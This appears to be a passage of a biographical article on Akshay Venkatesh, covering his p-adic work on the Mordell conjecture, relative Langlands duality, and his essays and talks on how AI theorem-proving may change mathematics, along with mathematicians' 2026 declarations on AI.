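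The next step uses p-adic numbers, two of which are close if their difference is divisible by a high power of p. Points with the same remainders modulo p form a disc, and there are only finitely many discs. For example, the curve x⁴ + y⁴ = 1 has eight points modulo 5, so it has eight discs of 5-adic points, and its four rational points lie in different discs. For all P in a disc, one can identify the cohomology of X_P with a single vector space, on which a fixed linear map φ, called Frobenius, acts. Only a subspace, part of the Hodge filtration, moves with P. Power series in the coordinate of P, called p-adic periods, describe the subspace's position.

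A branch of number theory called p-adic Hodge theory recovers φ and the subspace from the Galois representation. If P and Q have the same representation, some linear map that commutes with φ must carry the subspace of P to that of Q. Few linear maps commute with φ, so they can move a given subspace to only a small set of positions. If the periods range over a larger set, P has to satisfy a p-adic power-series equation that is not identically zero, and such an equation has only finitely many solutions in the disc.

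Lawrence and Venkatesh use topology to show that the periods vary widely. The same power series describe the periods over the complex numbers, where P can move around loops in the curve. Each loop transforms the cohomology of X_P, and they prove that there are enough of these transformations that the periods cannot all lie in any small set. They must also deal with representations that are not semisimple. Faltings had proved that the representations he needed are always semisimple, which was one of the hard parts of his argument. Lawrence and Venkatesh show instead that only a few points can have representations that are not semisimple.

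Because their proof avoids that theorem, X_P need not have any connection with abelian varieties (the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves), on which Faltings relied. The paper also treats hypersurfaces, the shapes defined by a single polynomial equation, that stay smooth modulo every prime outside a fixed finite set. If the dimension and degree are large enough, the coefficients of these hypersurfaces satisfy some additional polynomial equation, so the hypersurfaces cannot be spread throughout the space of all hypersurfaces. This result is weaker than finiteness. With Ellenberg, the two later proved that the number of integral points up to height B on many such parameter spaces grows more slowly than any positive power of B.

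Neither Faltings's proof nor the new one limits how large the coordinates of a rational point can be, so neither can be used to prove that a list of points is complete. Lawrence co-wrote a survey, *Two recent p-adic approaches towards the (effective) Mordell conjecture* (2019), on how p-adic methods might help with that.

### Relative Langlands duality

The Langlands program is a collection of theorems and conjectures linking number theory to representation theory. It predicts that the lists of numbers Hecke operators produce from automorphic forms for a group G of matrices match Galois representations with values in a dual group Ǧ. The group GL(n) of invertible n × n matrices is its own dual.

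An automorphic form gives numbers called periods, which are integrals over special subsets such as the orbits in Waldspurger's formula, and a Galois representation gives values of L-functions. Hecke found a classic formula relating the two. For a modular form f that vanishes at infinity, the integral of f(iy)y^(s−1) over all positive y equals (2π)^(−s)Γ(s)L(f, s), where Γ is the gamma function. Mathematicians have since found many more such formulas, often by separate arguments.

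Ben-Zvi, Sakellaridis and Venkatesh began *Relative Langlands Duality* (2024), which runs to more than 450 pages, during the 2017-18 program that Venkatesh led at the Institute for Advanced Study. They propose organizing periods and L-functions by labeling both with Hamiltonian spaces. These resemble the spaces physicists use to describe moving bodies, in which every position coordinate has a matching momentum, and they come with a group of symmetries. A space M with symmetry group G should have a dual space M̌ with symmetry group Ǧ. The period that M defines should equal the L-function that M̌ defines, and the same should hold with M and M̌ exchanged.

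| Space on one side | Space on the other | Known theory that the pair covers |
|---|---|---|
| GL(1) acting on a line | The same | Tate and Iwasawa's treatment of zeta functions |
| PGL(2) acting on PGL(2)/A, with A the diagonal matrices | SL(2) acting on a plane | Hecke's integral; Eisenstein series |
| Pairs of GL(n) matrices acting on n × n matrices | The same group acting on a family of n-dimensional spaces | Godement–Jacquet and Rankin–Selberg integrals |

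The table lists only the positions. M also includes the momenta, which reveal extra symmetry. On a line, for example, the Fourier transform exchanges position and momentum, and John Tate used this exchange in his thesis to derive the functional equation of the zeta function.

The duality links the two formulas in the last row, which were proved separately. Roger Godement and Hervé Jacquet's formula dates from 1972, and the Rankin–Selberg formula for GL(n) from about 1981. In the new framework they are a single pair read in opposite directions. The pairing also has a model in physics, where Davide Gaiotto and Edward Witten had worked out how electric–magnetic duality exchanges boundary conditions of two gauge theories.

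Much of this is still conjecture, though many of the numerical statements have been proved for particular pairs, some decades ago. The geometric versions, which replace numbers with sheaves (families of vector spaces spread over a space), are mostly open. Ben-Zvi and colleagues describe their main contribution as definitions and formulations, and concede that the paper "leaves open many more questions than it answers". They work over function fields and avoid ramification, the bad behaviour that can occur at individual primes. Zhengyu Mao, Chen Wan and Lei Zhang have since formulated the period conjecture over number fields too, as *Bump-Friedberg type periods beyond the cuspidal spectrum* (2026) recounts. *A relative trace formula identity for non-tempered spherical varieties* (2025) notes that there is a procedure for finding the dual of a given M in the "polarized" case, where positions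 can be separated from momenta, but none in general.

In other recent work, Venkatesh and Eric Chen worked out examples in which the spaces have singular points, which the 2024 definitions exclude. He and Amina Abdurrahman studied L-values for symplectic representations up to square factors, which is relevant to the square roots of L-functions that some dual pairs require. His other recent papers include one with X. Wang on the 6j symbol, a number assigned to a tetrahedron with a representation on each of its six edges, and an account of class field theory after David Hilbert and Philipp Furtwängler.

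Other mathematicians are now proving parts of the duality. *Towards the Relative Langlands Duality for Orthosymplectic Pairs* (2026) proves a special case of the local conjecture that goes beyond the polarized setting. In *Gross–Prasad conjecture in geometric Langlands* (2026), Chen and Wang prove part of the geometric conjecture for rotation groups in n and n − 1 dimensions. Their theorem covers one of the two components of the space of irreducible Galois-type data, and they expect similar methods to work for the other. They had planned to compute only Euler characteristics (alternating sums of dimensions), but Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro whether one could prove something stronger, and this led to one of the two propositions the proof depends on.

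In another case, AI produced the whole first proof. Liu and Wang had conjectured a commutator relation, a rule for what happens when one applies certain operations in a different order, and had proved it only under extra assumptions. On 22 September 2026 the AI system Rethlas, helped by the checking system OSVerify, proved it without those assumptions in about an hour, according to *Automorphic commutator relations in relative geometric Langlands* (2026). The paper's author then checked and rewrote the argument. Another AI system, Danus, running on GPT-6 Astra, did not solve the problem within five hours, and three attempts through GPT-6 Astra's web interface also failed. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which describes OSVerify, says the work used no formal proof checker.

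## How he came to write on AI, 2021 to 2026

Venkatesh wrote his first essay on machines that prove theorems in 2021, several years before AI systems first proved results in relative Langlands duality. In it he considers how automation might change mathematical research. The essay set the agenda for the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium in Toronto.

### The first essay and the replies in Toronto

In the essay, Venkatesh imagines aleph(0), a machine that does mathematics, and asks how mathematicians decide what a result is worth. The subjects are connected because mathematicians often admire a theorem for how hard it was to prove, and a machine could make hard proofs easy. Status is another main theme. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney said he had not really thought of status as a driving force in mathematics before he read the essay.

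The symposium, "The Changing Face of Mathematical Research", opened on 17 October 2022, according to the Fields Institute's *Public Opening of the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (2022). Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, spoke about what makes a statement interesting. In his abstract, the Fields Institute's *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, he thought it unlikely that computers could do the proving while humans used their taste to tell them what to prove, which is a common hope. He argued that a program that cannot tell interesting statements from boring ones will not be able to prove much. He agreed with Venkatesh that interest depends partly on objective features of how a statement fits into the rest of mathematics, so a computer might learn to recognize it. If he is right, mathematicians may not remain the only judges of what is interesting once machines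 prove hard theorems.

Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University who has written papers with Venkatesh, worried more about teaching. In *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (2022), an issue of his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, he called automated teaching the most immediate danger, because universities would no longer need graduate teaching assistants or most of their faculty. Teaching pays for much of pure mathematics, so automating it could shrink the profession even if machines proved no new theorems.

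Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University, spoke about how mathematicians' views on the value of different kinds of proof have changed, which is the subject of the Fields Institute's *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics*. Ochigame also broke the question about the machine aleph(0) into stages. The machine might check existing proofs, find new proofs that people easily understand, or find ones that they do not.

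Simon DeDeo, a social scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Harris an example of a machine changing what mathematicians want. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. DeDeo said that once there was a computer-assisted proof, even an inelegant one, looking for a human proof became less appealing. He also remembered a rule of thumb called "conservation of difficulty", which he thought came from Venkatesh. It holds that a lemma is probably wrong if it lets you prove things you don't deserve. DeDeo noted that machines don't need this rule because they can derive an obvious falsehood from a false lemma.

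### The Bulletin issues of 2024

The Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society published its two special issues in 2024. Venkatesh wrote the introduction, "Will machines change mathematics?", with Harris, Maia Fraser, Andrew Granville, Colin McLarty and Emily Riehl. Many of the contributors listed in Chambert-Loir's *Bulletin of the AMS issue* (2024) had also taken part in the symposium.

One of them, Jeremy Avigad, had quoted Henry David Thoreau in Toronto and urged mathematicians to live their mathematical lives deliberately. Harris repeated the phrase in *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values* (2024), where he criticized colleagues for imagining a mechanical future for mathematics while ignoring the wider debate about AI. In *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (2023), Ochigame asked how automation might change the way mathematicians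 divide work and credit.

The contributors disagreed about how much mathematics machines would be able to do. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Skuse that AI tools could do undergraduate mathematics but that he had seen no evidence of autonomous research. He joked that anyone who believed the hype would expect AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Fraser, who works in both geometry and machine learning, thought machines would quite likely be able to prove most of what pure mathematicians can.

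### Concepts and the effort they save

Venkatesh developed his own view in "(Re)imagining mathematics in an age of reasoning machines", the first of his Ahlfors lectures at Harvard University. He expanded the lecture into the 2025 essay *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, which is mostly about how mathematicians think, whereas his first essay was about what they value.

He begins with how little of that thinking appears in formal mathematics. He admits that he does not really know the axioms for a group. When he has to teach them, he imagines some examples and counterexamples and writes down properties until they distinguish the two. Machines handle axioms easily. William McCune used a program called OTTER to show that a single equation is enough to define a group. The proof takes about thirty lines, and Venkatesh challenges his readers to work out how each of the first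 three lines leads to the next. Splitting the steps would make each one easier to follow but the whole proof unmanageably long. He concludes that a machine whose proofs people can understand must, by design or otherwise, reflect something of human psychology.

People manage by using concepts, by which he means the specialized vocabulary, such as "group" or "Hilbert space", that mathematicians use to think and communicate. In a Hilbert space of functions, for example, each function is treated as a point. Suppose f is at most 1 away from g, and g is at most 1 away from h. Then f is at most 2 away from h, and if the distance is exactly 2, g must be the midpoint. This is obvious for points in ordinary space, but without the concept, one would have to prove it from inequalities between integrals.

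Venkatesh compares two solutions to an olympiad problem, his own and one from Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof, to show that machines may not need the same concepts as people. The problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b such that the greatest common divisor (gcd) of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large n. The only such pair is a = b = 1, for which the gcd is always 2.

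The pair a = 2, b = 7, for example, fails. At n = 3 the two numbers are 15 and 345, with gcd 15, and at n = 4 they are 23 and 2,403, with gcd 1. Ruling the pair out also requires a proof that the gcd keeps changing however large n gets.

Venkatesh works modulo one prime p at a time, keeping only remainders after division by p. If the gcd is eventually constant, p must divide it either for all large n or for none. For the pair 2 and 7, the prime 3 divides the gcd when n is odd but not when n is even, and 5 divides it only when n is 3, 7, 11 and so on. Either prime rules out the pair. In general, any odd prime that divides ab + 1 rules out the pair a, b in the same way. So ab + 1 must be a power of 2, and a further argument modulo 4 leaves only a = b = 1.

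AlphaProof's solution uses the modulus ab + 1 from the start. For 2 and 7 this is 15, and a single calculation shows that 15 divides the gcd at n = 3, 7, 11, ... but not at n = 4, 8, 12, .... Since 15 is 3 × 5, this calculation covers both primes at once. Venkatesh does not know how the system arrived at ab + 1, and he doubts that it helps to describe the process in terms of human thought.

Venkatesh chose primes out of habit. They are convenient for people, who can add, multiply, divide and even take logarithms modulo a prime much as they did at school, whereas modulo 15 they cannot divide by 3 or 5. Nothing suggests that AlphaProof benefits from this convenience. Familiarity can also mislead people. Venkatesh made an invalid division in his first solution and noticed it only when he wrote up the argument for the essay.

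The two solutions are fairly similar. Both use modular arithmetic, and Venkatesh says that a trained number theorist can easily pass from one to the other. Current AI systems also learn from human mathematics and may pick up human concepts from it. A sharper test would be whether a machine that started with only the rules of logic could find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a question that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University credits Peter Sarnak, Venkatesh's doctoral adviser, with popularizing.

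The essay's main argument is that machines compete with mathematical concepts, because both save mental effort. A concept condenses a large body of mathematics into something small enough to remember and pass on. Mathematicians with good machines will therefore have less reason to learn some concepts or to invent others. Venkatesh gives the example of a paper he wrote with Amina Abdurrahman. Its appendix sets up an elaborate theory to decide whether a single number is positive or negative. He likes the theory but says they would not have bothered with it if a machine could have found the sign.

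Such savings can lead to missed discoveries. Kontorovich pointed out in Philadelphia in July 2026 that Carl Friedrich Gauss might never have noticed how the frequency of primes relates to the logarithm if he had not compiled long tables by hand.

Mathematicians would still need concepts to communicate, and communication may favour different ones. Ben-Zvi, Sakellaridis and Venkatesh worked out much of relative Langlands duality while they had only examples and expected properties for one of its central concepts, the hyperspherical variety. They needed its five axioms mainly to explain it to others. Venkatesh expects mathematicians to adapt concepts for talking to machines too, as people already do with search queries and prompts. He thinks the vocabulary may change so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future could barely understand each other.

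### Cryptomorphism

He supports this forecast with past changes in mathematical language. He takes the term "cryptomorphism" from Garrett Birkhoff and uses it more loosely, to mean a translation between two equivalent bodies of mathematics that people picture differently.

One of his examples began with a conversation at Stanford. Pure mathematicians usually find the eigenvalues of a matrix, the factors by which it stretches certain directions, as the roots of a polynomial. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the polynomial is x² − 4x + 3 and the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. His colleague Jack Poulson, an expert in numerical linear algebra, thought this was silly. To find a polynomial's roots, Poulson would write down a matrix with that characteristic polynomial and apply the QR algorithm.

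That algorithm writes the matrix as a product QR, where Q preserves lengths and R has only zeros below its diagonal. It then multiplies the factors in the opposite order, as RQ, and repeats both steps on the result. In the example, the diagonal entries change from 2 and 2 to 2.8 and 1.2, and then to about 2.98 and 1.02, close to 3 and 1.

Pure mathematicians think of this factorization as Gram–Schmidt orthonormalization, which replaces a set of directions with perpendicular ones. The two descriptions are equivalent, but swapping Q and R makes little sense in terms of perpendicular directions. Pure mathematicians did not discover the QR algorithm, and few of those Venkatesh has asked know it.

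Another example shows how a change of language can hide a good proof. Heinrich Weber's algebra textbook uses three special functions where modern authors prefer a single one, called j. Weber's are often much easier to compute with by hand. At √−11, one of them is a root of x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2, while the equation for j has a coefficient with 15 digits. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, used Weber's functions to solve Gauss's class number one problem, which asks for all imaginary quadratic fields with unique factorization. Mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death. They distrusted some imprecise passages in Weber, and Heegner was an outsider, but Venkatesh suspects they also disregarded it because Weber's explicit style had gone out of fashion. Venkatesh says the theory behind these functions may be why he became a number theorist.

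These cases show that mathematicians can stop understanding one another's languages, even when humans invented all of them. Venkatesh does not offer the cases as direct evidence about machines.

His conclusion starts from a definition by Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh, who call mathematics the study of mental objects with reproducible properties. For example, someone who learns what a right angle is may forget it, but is unlikely to remember it slightly wrong. On this definition, communication is part of what mathematics is. But reproducing an advanced concept in another person's mind takes years of training, and mathematicians cannot assume that society will always provide that training. He therefore wants mathematicians to put communication at the centre of their subject and to talk much more with people outside it.

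### Philadelphia, July 2026

By the 2026 Congress, mathematicians were divided over the prospect of machines overtaking them. Jacob Tsimerman, one of that year's Fields medallists, was about to leave for OpenAI and told Scientific American that AI would very shortly be better than mathematicians at research. Several colleagues called his statements irresponsible.

In the discussion that Quanta Magazine recorded on 26 July, Venkatesh urged caution about the premises of such forecasts, but was willing to suppose that machines could prove theorems and ask questions that people found just as interesting. He compared this to arriving at graduate school and meeting people who were much better at mathematics than he was. He said he had decided that he was happy to spend his life on a beautiful field without being the best at it. He nearly left mathematics in those years, so he probably reached this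 view more slowly than the anecdote suggests.

He also questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. He thinks of his own work as closer to storytelling. He explores a landscape and looks for an account of it that will interest his colleagues, with proofs as part of the grammar. He saw no reason a machine could not produce something he would find interesting. Kontorovich had just given the example of an OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. A week later, human mathematicians used ideas from its solution to settle the sum-product problem.

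Venkatesh thinks it is more useful to ask how machines will change what mathematicians value than whether machines can do what they value now. He hoped that mathematicians would come to value human understanding more and to embrace their subject as one of the humanities as well as a science. He said that they have stressed the science since the Second World War, partly because this makes funding easier to get. This points to a difficulty with his proposal, since funding for the humanities is insecure. An audience member noted that other disciplines also claim to sharpen minds and enrich lives, and asked whether mathematicians needed a better case for their own.

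Venkatesh was considering interviewing postdoctoral applicants, because language models make written applications harder to judge. He expected journals to come under great strain and was confident that teaching and exposition would gain prestige. He said that mathematics should keep room for independent-minded people, including those who refuse to use AI.

### The declarations of 2026

Mathematicians issued three collective statements on AI that year. The first was the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It calls for open disclosure of AI use, proper credit for human work, and public research laboratories independent of industry. Harris and Ochigame belonged to the working group of 16 that wrote it. Venkatesh was not in the group, but he may have signed the declaration, as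 thousands of others did. Its *Signatories* page lists his co-author David Ben-Zvi.

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks, and called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The initial signatories included the other three medallists of 2018 and Elon Lindenstrauss, Venkatesh's co-author on cubic fields. Venkatesh was not among them, though the group invited further signatures. His absence does not show that he disagreed, and much of the text is close to what he had said in July. Gowers did not sign either and gave his reasons in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), but we cannot infer Venkatesh's reasons from his.

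The third statement concerned dangers far beyond mathematics. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society wrote to its president. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and what it means for humanity. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, gives the number of signatories but not their names, so it does not show whether Venkatesh, who is also a Fellow, signed. He did not discuss existential risk in the 2025 essay or in Philadelphia.

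### The proofs of autumn 2026

That autumn, AI advanced too quickly even for people trying to comment on it. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker describes preparing a post in two successive weeks and being interrupted each time by news, first of a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and then of an AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, in the year Buzzard had named as a joke. Venkatesh had given no dates, but these results make his supposition in July about machines that prove theorems look much less hypothetical. His forecast that mathematical language will change will take longer to judge. The first version of the Riemann proof is far too long for anyone to read for insight. Mathematicians may invent new concepts to understand it, or decide that a checked proof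 is enough.
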